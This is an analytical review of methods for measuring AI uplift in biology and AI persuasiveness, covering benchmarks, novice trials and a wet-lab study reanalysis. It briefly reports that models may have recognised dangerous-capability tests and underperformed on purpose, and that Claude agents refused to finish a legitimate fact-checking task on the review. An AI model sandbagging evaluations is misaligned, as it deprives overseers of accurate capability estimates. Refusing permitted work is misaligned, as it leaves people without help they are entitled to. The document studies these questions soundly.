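Harmless projects show what a program can check before laboratory testing. For example, GPT-5 designed batches of experiments for a robotic laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks. OpenAI had a program check each design first, to remove "paper experiments" that read well but that the robots couldn't carry out. The program could establish that an experiment was possible, but the result could only be found by running it in the laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design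 capabilities* (2026) reports evidence, also from laboratory tests, that proteins designed by the models bound to five targets.

### Questions with fixed answers

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Virologists with PhDs wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model must pick every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would rarely work, because even six statements allow 64 possible combinations.

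Thirty-six virology experts averaged 22.1% on the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports a score of about 61% for OpenAI's newest model. The model scored about the same on a revised version that is harder to answer by shortcuts, which suggests that shortcuts don't explain much of its lead over the experts.

All-or-nothing marking makes the lead look bigger, though. If a question has six statements and a person judges each one correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, that person gets the whole question right only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Someone who judges each statement correctly 92% of the time gets 61% of whole questions right. A fairly modest advantage on each statement could therefore produce a gap about as large as the one between the experts and GPT-6.2 Astra.

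A high VCT score shows that a model can pick the diagnosis specialists consider right when it is given a description of a laboratory problem and a list of possible answers. A beginner in the lab would also have to notice the problem, describe it well enough for the model to help, and carry out the advice.

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers laboratory research more broadly. Each question has one correct option, so a program can mark the answers. Its successor, *LABBench2*, includes tasks on scientific literature, databases, figures and protocols. A fixed program marks some of its tasks and an LLM judge marks the others, where the usual doubts about such judges apply.

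OpenAI removed the answer options from 108 LAB-Bench questions, which each describe a published protocol with a serious error and ask how to fix it. This makes the task more realistic, because real problems don't come with a list of possible solutions. The table compares the best GPT-5.6 score on this and three other sets with the threshold that OpenAI based on human experts. "Tacit knowledge" means know-how that people learn by doing the work and seldom write down.

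| Question set | Format | Expert bar | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems (VCT) | Choose all true statements | 31% | 55.5% |
| Errors in published protocols | Written answer | 54% | 43.5% |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple choice | 80% | 84.1% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Written answer | 36.4% | 48.0% |

The model scored below the expert baseline only on the published protocols, whereas one would expect the opposite if it had simply memorised the literature. But the baselines aren't equally high. For the tacit-knowledge questions, OpenAI used the experts' most common answers. For the other tests, it used roughly the score that the top fifth of experts reached, and different experts took each test. Only 12 people set the baseline for the unpublished protocols, so two or three strong or weak participants could have moved it a lot.

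OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 scored slightly lower than the older GPT-5.5 on the last two sets. OpenAI suggests that the tests may be saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models, and that the differences may be noise. Saturation is plausible at a score of 84.1%, but it would be odd at 48.0% unless many of the remaining questions have answers that nobody could work out from the description.

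Scores also depend on how testers count refusals. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 60 of the other 80 right. Its score is 60% if testers count refusals as wrong, 75% if they leave refusals out, as SecureBio does, and 80% if they count refusals as right, as OpenAI did for the tacit-knowledge questions. That adjustment raised GPT-5.4's score on those questions from 65% to 83.8%. Counting refusals as right gives a cautious upper limit on what the model knows, while counting them as wrong comes closer to what an ordinary user would get.

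### Computing tasks

Some biological work is done entirely on a computer, and a program can sometimes score the results against real measurements. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model receives 5,000 protein sequences with laboratory measurements and predicts the withheld measurements for 1,000 more. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the proteins in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the real one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, compared with 0.288 for a simple method based on an existing protein model. OpenAI had set 0.600 as the level that would concern it.

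A high score on held-out data is good evidence that the model is accurate, because the answers came from experiments. But the score covers only one property of one family of proteins, measured in one way. The model might do much worse on an unfamiliar family, as the chemistry predictors do on unfamiliar molecules.

In another test, the model designs DNA sequences with a particular property. Other predictive models score the designs, but nobody makes the sequences. OpenAI calls these predictive models "oracles", though in Barr and colleagues' terms they are neither sound nor complete. GPT-5.6 Sol's designs beat those of a free design program 13.7% of the time, far below OpenAI's 90% threshold. If a later model reached that threshold, some of its designs might have scored well because of the predictors' mistakes, as probably happened among the 40,000 molecules in the 2022 drug-discovery experiment.

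OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) added three exploratory tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their descriptions. One test, EUREKA-Bench, requires the model to invent and program new methods for prediction problems in five areas of computational biology. A program measures how accurately each method predicts held-out results, and a separate grade covers its novelty.

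OpenAI treats this as a proxy for scientific creativity, which might lead a model to dangerous research that nobody has anticipated. The accuracy score is hard to dispute, but novelty is a matter of judgement, because an idea can look new to a grader who hasn't read the paper it came from. A model could also do well by combining known techniques skilfully, which is useful but isn't quite what OpenAI is worried about.

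### Predicting unpublished results

Published findings are a poor test of whether a model can predict experiments, because the model may have read them in training or be able to look them up. For its Bio-Probe test, OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026 and hadn't yet shared the results publicly. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supported it.

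This is about as fair as a biology test can be. The model can't have memorized the answer, and lab experiments have already established it, so the score doesn't depend on whether a grader finds the model's reasoning convincing. Related papers could still give the model hints, but a human scientist would use the same hints.

The main weakness is that the test includes only 21 experiments. If the model's estimates were turned into yes-or-no predictions, random guessing would get at least 14 of the 21 right about 9% of the time, so a score of two-thirds would be weak evidence of skill. Scientists also tend to test ideas they expect to hold up. If 15 of the 21 experiments supported their hypotheses, a program that always answered "yes" would be right 71% of the time, so a useful comparison has to include that program.

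Even a very good score would show only that the model has a sense of which ideas are worth testing, not that it could write a procedure for testing them or that a beginner could follow that procedure.

### Simulated laboratory work

A simulation lets a model run experiments without a laboratory. *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* introduced SciGym, in which models plan experiments on simulated biological systems and analyse the resulting data. The testers have the equations behind each system, so they know the right answer exactly. Six language models were tested on 137 small systems. The more capable models did better, but all six did worse as the systems became more complex. Real cells are much more complex than any of these systems.

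The third exploratory test of GPT-6.2 Astra, by the firm Sequitur Research, simulated a longer job that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its first findings. It had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no human guidance once the run had started.

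Success in a simulation would show that a model can keep a long project on course and respond sensibly to problems, which a question set can't test. But a simulation includes only the problems its designers thought of, so contamination, for example, can't ruin a sample unless someone programmed it. The Sequitur test also assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so its results are more relevant to what the model could do for a professional laboratory than for a lone amateur. Turner quotes OpenAI's admission that it doesn't yet have a threshold for a concerning result.

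### What novices gained on a computer

All these tests measure the model alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) instead measured what people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments could do with a model's help. "Dual-use" knowledge has both beneficial and harmful uses. The study used eight benchmarks. Six were question sets, including VCT, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The other two involved long computing or design tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

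Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy worked through the question sets over two months, alternating between tasks with LLMs and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did the long tasks. Each usually did one task, with or without LLMs. The LLMs were mostly models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and participants could compare answers from several of them.

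The main reported result is that novices with LLMs were "4.16× more accurate", but this figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). LLM access multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 4.16. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a risk ratio of roughly 3.5. This is still a large effect, but most answers were wrong in both conditions.

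The gain varied by task. On VCT, novices scored 27.7% with LLMs and 5.1% without. On a similar set about human pathogens, they scored 41.3% with LLMs and 10.4% without. On a long virology design task, however, LLM users did slightly worse, at 53.4% against 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, which probably removed much of the advantage of using an LLM to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is hard to interpret.

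Novices using LLMs beat the expert average on three of the four benchmarks that had one. The comparison probably overstates their advantage, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no LLMs, while novices had ample time.

On many benchmarks, the LLMs did better alone than the novices who were using them. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5% and the assisted novices 42.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the assisted novices did better, scoring 27.8% to the best model's 21.1%. So a model's own score can overestimate or underestimate what a person would achieve with it.

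The results on confidence may matter more to anyone trying to use these answers. When they said they were 100% sure, LLM users were right only about 45% of the time and internet users about 35%. Like the evaluators, both groups lacked an oracle, and reading the answer carefully didn't make up for it. In a laboratory, a confident mistake might waste weeks of work before anyone noticed it.

The study has several other weaknesses:

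- Only ten people produced the results on the six question sets. They answered many questions, but their individual abilities and habits could have affected the averages.
- Participants knew whether they had an LLM, and those without one may have tried less hard. Most of those doing written tasks were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to persevere.
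- Some participants already had experience in testing or prompting language models, so they may have used the LLMs better than typical beginners would.
- A few found questions from LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam online.

The study also found that 89.6% of LLM users gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. This is worrying, but a lack of complaints is weaker evidence than a count of the models' refusals.

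Most importantly, none of this work involved laboratory experiments. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a physical trial in which LLMs helped less than many experts had expected, and its results contrast with those of benchmarks.

### From a score to a risk

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews hundreds of papers on this subject, focusing on what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner had spent about 15 years in and around biodefence before the review.

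A benchmark score is far from a risk estimate, which also needs to include how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could get materials and equipment, how long they would persist, and whether someone would stop them. If attackers lack only access to a laboratory, doubling a model's VCT score may add almost nothing to the danger, but a smaller improvement could matter a great deal if they lack only someone to ask when an experiment fails.

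OpenAI assumes that hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting are among the main obstacles for novices, so its tests concentrate on them. Because GPT-5.6 passed three of the four expert thresholds, OpenAI treats the model as "High" risk in biology as a precaution, though it says physical studies might change its mind. This is a reasonable way to choose safeguards under uncertainty, but it isn't evidence that a novice with GPT-5.6 could make a weapon.

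A falling score is also hard to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the new models did slightly worse on the tests for "High" biological risk and slightly better on those for "Critical", the next level up. He worries that they may have recognised the tests and held back. GPT-6.2 Astra did show more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra, but noise would explain the small changes in score equally well.

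OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether GPT-6.2 Astra, without its safeguards, would produce dangerous ideas in response to open-ended prompts. The experts found that it struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. OpenAI withheld the details because publishing them could be dangerous, so outsiders can't check the finding.

Model refusals can hinder even literature checking. Turner gave a group of Claude agents the draft review and its sources and asked them to verify every claim and statistic. The work went well at first, but nearly every model Turner tried eventually refused because of the subject matter, so Turner finished the checking by hand.

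## What did a laboratory trial show, and how did its marking mislead?

The largest physical trial of whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory found no clear benefit on its main measure. Almost nine months after the results came out, a second team reviewed participants' notebooks and found that one of the intermediate marks was far too generous. Many people in the AI group had followed plans that couldn't work, but the marking made their failures look like poor laboratory technique.

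### How the trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Active Site, a research non-profit, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions.

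Participants attempted five tasks: measuring very small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production were the "core" tasks, which stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody could combine the products into anything dangerous.

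Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts. Staff taught safety but no technique. They gave participants goals and left them to work out the methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The internet group's devices blocked AI tools. Four people in that group admitted using AI occasionally, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

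The participants were new to laboratory work, but they weren't typical members of the public. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Those who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, on a scale where the general average is 100.

Participants knew which group they were in, but the people marking their work did not. Two couriers collected samples under code names and shuffled the groups' samples together before handing them over. The markers then measured what each person had made, which is about as close as biology gets to an execution check. Setting the pass marks still required some judgement. After the trial ended, but before they knew who was in which group, the researchers cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level. They had given participants too little material to reach the old mark, and they based the new one on what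 their own staff could achieve.

### The results

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The table gives the success rate for each task and the risk ratio, which is above 1 when the AI group did better.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
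| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Cell culture provides the best evidence that AI helped. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 6% of the time (*P* = 0.059). The gap was wider among the 128 people who attended regularly, where 79.7% of AI users passed, against 62.5% of the others (*P* = 0.025). AI users also passed about six days sooner on average. These results don't settle the question, because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the extra chances of a lucky result. Both *P* values are also well above the 0.005 threshold that the *Principles and Guidelines*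 recommend for such trials.

### Why nine completions settle so little

Only nine people completed the core tasks, and if two more AI users had finished, the risk ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 1.18, reversing the result. The 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances of finishing by about three quarters or more than doubling them.

Far fewer participants finished than Hong and colleagues had planned for. They chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, but only 6.6% of the internet group did. At that rate, they calculate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Such a doubling would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, an increase that would matter to biosecurity officials.

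Success was also concentrated in a few people. Only 14 of the 76 internet users passed the cloning task, and they included at least five of the nine who produced the virus. Random assignment balances ability on average, but when so few people can finish, one group can easily end up with more of them.

To get more out of the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in a single statistical model that allowed for differences between people. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a "typical" task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%. For completing all three core tasks, the estimated multiplier was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

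The upper limit is probably the most useful of these numbers, because it makes a fivefold or tenfold effect look very unlikely for these models and these users. The estimate of 1.4 deserves less weight, because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it uses evidence from easy tasks to draw conclusions about hard ones.

AI users also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues report that the AI group did better at 21 of 22 recorded steps, though the count in Active Site's own summary is 16 of 17. Either count is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A few persistent people can therefore put their group ahead at every step. Some steps also required very little, such as reporting that one had started.

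### What experts had expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the result before it was known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

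The forecasts implied that about 21 people in the AI group would finish, but only four did. However, the trial can't rule out the relative benefit the forecasters expected, because the risk ratio implied by their forecasts, 2.25, is inside the trial's interval.

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, mainly because they overrated beginners in both groups. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, though the groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them could be noise. The general optimism about AI is understandable, since models score well on written tests. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that they outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work.

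Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters for the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After learning the trial's results, 65 of them answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small change seems about right for a single trial of novices with such an uncertain result.

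### The mark that passed too many people

The final tests measured what people had made, but some of the intermediate marks relied on weaker evidence. In the cloning task, participants first had to work out which pieces of DNA to join and by what method, which can be done on a computer, and then join them by hand. The trial recorded whether each person had requested the correct materials, and 56 of the 60 AI users who requested anything got credit for it. Only 12 went on to complete the task. These results made it look as though nearly everyone had a sound plan and most then failed at the bench.

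In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), of SecureBio and RAND, checked this against the participants' notebooks. They found that many people had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but had then used the wrong ones. Requesting the right DNA therefore didn't show that a participant would use it.

The team therefore looked at what each person used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had the wrong combination, including the four the trial had already marked wrong. Another four had the right combination but the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked.

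| AI users in the cloning task | Original marking | Recount from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Appeared to have a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Apparent success rate at the bench | 21% | up to 41% |

The original mark was a very poor test of whether a participant had a workable plan. All 29 people who had one passed (100% sensitivity), but so did 27 of the 31 who didn't (13% specificity). Hong and colleagues accurately described the step, saying only that the participant "requested the correct materials". The error came from reading this as evidence that the participant knew what to do with the materials.

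Correcting the false passes changed the explanation for the failures. Under the original marking, 44 people seemed to have failed because of their lab work. After the recount, only 17 of them had clearly started with a workable plan, and the other 27 would have failed however well they did the lab work.

The 41% figure is an upper limit on how well the whole group would have done with a good plan. People who solved the puzzle may have been more careful in the lab, and some with bad plans would surely have made practical mistakes too. The recount depends on what participants wrote in their notebooks and covers only the final attempt.

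#### How much of this was the AI's fault?

Rodriguez and colleagues also read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem in the original study. This is good evidence that bad advice contributed to the failures, but it doesn't show that a model misled the participant in all 31 cases where the plan was unworkable. A participant might have asked a vague question, left out information the model needed, or ignored a correct answer. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore say that model mistakes may explain part of the low uplift.

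The recount doesn't change the main result either. Four AI users and five internet users still count as having completed the core tasks, because the final tests didn't depend on the intermediate mark. But the recount does weaken one comparison between the groups. Hong and colleagues report that AI users and internet users requested the correct materials at similar rates. Since a correct request was such poor evidence of a workable plan, the quality of the two groups' plans could have differed a good deal despite these similar rates.

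### Would newer models have given better advice?

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from mid-2025 made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models also performed much worse on badly written prompts. This may matter as much as the mistakes, because beginners often don't know which details to include. A model that gives the right answer only to a well-posed question is mostly useful to people who already understand the problem.

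If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench, roughly 25 people would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. That is about 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is close to the best case, since it assumes that everyone would have followed the advice and been as good at the bench as the 29. The calculation covers only one of the three core tasks.

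Better answers on a computer are not the same as better results in a laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that future trials with newer models could find greater uplift, which is a reasonable prediction but has to be tested in a trial.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Some commentators thought the trial's result confirmed that laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, such as knowing by sight when cells are healthy, and that even accurate text from a chatbot can therefore give a beginner only limited help. Others thought it showed only that the models weren't good enough yet.

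Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Their team, also at SecureBio, estimates that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or in weeks without one. They estimate that learning to follow a procedure in order and spot common failures takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but they object to relying on inexperience with the basics for security, because they believe the simplest routes to misuse require only the basics.

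As evidence, they cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American universities awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students a year, some still at school, who enter a competition to engineer biological systems. These numbers show that many people can learn laboratory skills, but they are weaker evidence about a person working alone, because nearly all of those students had teachers and a laboratory that somebody else had set up.

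The trial is better evidence on this point, and some of it favours Jia and colleagues. Without AI or a teacher, 55.3% of the internet group passed the cell culture task, although it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. Hong and colleagues call this much higher than they anticipated, yet they had assumed 53% in the simulations they used to plan the trial. Their assumptions for the other core tasks were far too high, at 58.5% for cloning (actual 18.4%) and 42% for virus production (actual 11.8%). So the task that seemed to depend most on manual skill went roughly as planned, while the one that began with a puzzle on a computer went much worse.

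The virus production results are harder to interpret because participants had to succeed at cell culture first, and it took about six weeks for half of the internet group to do so. Many people may have run out of time.

Even after the recount, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed to complete the cloning task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that beginners learn something from watching a technique that they don't get from reading about it. Heavier users of the models were not clearly more likely to pass cell culture. Over the course of the trial, AI users became less confident that AI was helping, while internet users became more convinced that it would have helped them.

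Hong and colleagues suggest that a specialist can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, whereas a beginner often can't do either, which would explain much of this. But a beginner who acts on a wrong answer has a different problem from one who can't carry out a right one, and more accurate models would help only with the first. The original marking didn't separate these problems, so the trial looked like stronger evidence for the tacit knowledge barrier than it was.

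In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) go much further than Jia and colleagues, arguing from examples that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The trial gives little support to this claim, at least for novices using mid-2025 models. Even with a laboratory and materials provided, about 95% of the AI group failed to complete three harmless tasks. But the participants were mostly students paid by the hour, with eight weeks to work, and a determined person might persist for much longer.

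### Later trials

When Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis in November, no trial of similar size had tested novices with 2026 models, and they described such studies as future work. The earlier hands-on studies that Hong and colleagues cite either had ten or fewer participants or were brief. OpenAI has physically tested a model's suggestions for improving a routine laboratory method, but that experiment assessed whether the suggestions were good, not whether a beginner could use them.

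Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argues in a post for METR (2026) that researchers should run such trials about twice a year. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than Righetti's figure of $2.9 million for developing the LAB-Bench question set. Once the participants are in place, adding another AI model costs little. Righetti considers skilled staff the main shortage, since the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. The post also lists the difficulty of searching hundreds of pages of conversations for the models' wrong advice, which the reanalysis shows is worth funding.

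Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict the results of a repeat trial. The median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. The forecasters made these predictions before the reanalysis, so they may have underestimated the benefit of better advice. Their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak rose to 0.7% when they considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group.

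A repeat of the trial would still leave out experts, the people who worry many biosecurity researchers most. Righetti notes that the trial addressed only whether AI lets novices do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. Testing whether AI helps a team of experts do something new would be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for original research. Trials also take longer than companies usually allow between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti proposes releasing first and tightening the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, but this works only for models that stay on the company's servers, because a company can't take back a model that people have downloaded.

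## Can a machine tell whether a persuasive message would persuade?

A program can usually detect that a model is trying to persuade somebody, and it can often work out from the person's replies whether the attempt succeeded. Predicting the effect from the message alone is much harder. In a 2026 test on real arguments with known outcomes, eight language models did only slightly better than chance.

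### Why persuasion has no oracle

An exploit that works on one copy of a program will usually work on an identical copy, but readers differ. A message that convinces one person may annoy another, and the same person may respond differently after a week's thought. Responses also vary with topic and country. There is therefore no single answer to whether a message would persuade. There is an answer for a particular person on a particular day, but nobody can observe it until that person has read the message.

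Checking a message's facts also provides little information about whether it would persuade, because a false message may persuade very well. Fact-checking helps more in chemistry, where a procedure with a false step will probably fail.

Even a perfect measure of persuasion would not show whether the persuaded person was worse off. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, unlike rational persuasion, which offers evidence the person can weigh. They regard manipulation as harmful in itself, and it also has a harmful outcome if the person changes a belief or behaviour and is worse off as a result.

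### Nine methods and seven winners

Researchers have built many automated substitutes for a human reader. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, October 2026) adapted nine published methods and ran them all on the same fifteen models. In some methods, the model writes a text and a judge or trained scorer rates it. In others, the model talks to a simulated person, played by another LLM, and a program records whether that LLM changes its stated opinion or hands over imaginary money.

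The researchers compared the methods' rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They set aside one method because its scores were too noisy. The rankings from the other eight had an average correlation of 0.25. At that level, two methods would agree on which of two models is more persuasive roughly 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Across all nine methods, seven different models ranked first. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on two methods and last on another.

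Noise in the scores explains little of this, because correcting for it raised the average only to 0.29. With only fifteen models, though, the interval around the average is wide, from 0.00 to 0.50. Most of the agreement came from the smallest models, which most methods ranked near the bottom. Among the five frontier models, the average was 0.00, so the choice of method could determine which of them looked most dangerous.

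#### Ability and willingness

Refusals account for part of the disagreement. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, since a model that declines persuades nobody. When they excluded refused and empty attempts, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

That calculation covers only direct refusals. In one of the nine methods, the model writes a paragraph supporting a false claim, and a simulated reader then answers a question about it. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the claim instead of supporting it. When it did support the claim, the simulated reader gave the false answer 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. Its low overall score mostly reflected unwillingness, so the 91% would be the more relevant figure for someone who had found a way past the model's safety training.

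The five methods that require honest argument agreed moderately with one another, while the three that require manipulation hardly agreed at all. This pattern could be a coincidence, because the researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the eight methods, and no grouping was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of attempts. Some of the agreement also reflects general ability. One method's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and following instructions, higher than its correlation with any other persuasion method, so its score adds little to those tests.

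A model's ranking also depends on which person is simulated. One method measures how far a model can move a simulated meat-eater towards eating less meat, and uses two characters, one easy to persuade and one hard. The models' rankings with the two characters had a correlation of −0.30, so models that did well with one tended to do badly with the other. Replacing the LLM that played the person changed the rankings less. In the two methods where the researchers tried it, the old and new rankings had correlations of 0.77 and 0.83.

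These results apply to the adapted versions of the methods, which differ from the originals in details such as length limits. The rankings differ too much to all be measuring the same ability, but the results don't show which method is best, because the study had no human outcomes to compare the rankings with.

### Can a model stand in for the reader?

For some individual arguments, there are records of whether they changed someone's mind. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it, then award a mark called a delta to any reply that changes their mind. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. They had eight LLMs play the original poster and judge separately whether each reply had changed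 their view.

The researchers measured agreement with the real posters using Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Half the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement was 50%. The best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with the posters 58.9% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.589 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.178. The worst, GPT-4o-mini, had a kappa of 0.079. Each of the eight models got between 41% and 46% of its judgements wrong.

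The wording of the task also had a large effect. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, it accepted 84% of the replies that had worked on the real poster and 75% of those that hadn't. When the researchers asked it to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, those figures fell to 24% and 17%. A tester could therefore make the same messages look more or less persuasive by changing the model's instructions.

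The models' judgments matched one another much more closely than they matched people's, and the models seemed to respond to different features of the text than people did. People were more likely to accept a reply that brought in new material, while the models' judgments favoured replies that stayed close to the original post.

The human labels also have limits. A reply without a delta may have contributed to a change of mind later in the discussion, or might have convinced a different reader. The models also had no information about the posters beyond the post itself. Their low scores make them poor oracles but don't prove that they read poorly, since another person might do badly at the same task.

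#### A judge that did much better

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a far more encouraging result from the same forum. DeepSeek-V3.2 read whole discussions and scored, from 1 to 9, how far the poster's attitude had changed. Measured against the deltas, its scores had an AUC of 96%, which means that a randomly chosen success had a 96% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 50%.

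However, the judge could see the poster's own replies and was instructed to base its score on them. It was recognising that someone had said they were convinced, which is much easier than predicting whether they would be. A program that can do this is still useful because it could count outcomes in thousands of conversations, but a real person has to take part in each one first. When Han and colleagues replaced the poster's last reply with one written by an LLM, the AUC fell to 66.9%.

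Han and colleagues also ran a small study in which five people held 50 conversations with a persuading model, and simulated versions of those people then debated the same topics. The average effect scores were similar, at 4.94 with the real people and 4.77 with the simulated ones, but the correlation across individual conversations was only 0.45. The averages may be similar partly because the researchers had told the simulated people to hold firm, since LLMs are otherwise too easy to influence.

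LLM judges do better when they only have to rate an argument. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite an earlier review that found that automated methods for scoring arguments agree strongly with people, while the evidence is mixed for methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour. In their own study, GPT-4o compared pairs of written justifications and agreed with 77% of 211 human verdicts on which was more persuasive (kappa 0.62). But the people who gave those verdicts were also only rating the justifications, and a reader can find an argument impressive without changing their mind.

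### Counting attempts instead

Some researchers avoid the problem by measuring whether a model tries to persuade. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which counts as an attempt any content apparently meant to shape, reinforce or change somebody's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds. The model under test talks to a simulated person about one of 600 topics, which range from harmless facts to serious crimes. An LLM evaluator then labels each of the model's messages as an attempt or not, and a separate check catches refusals.

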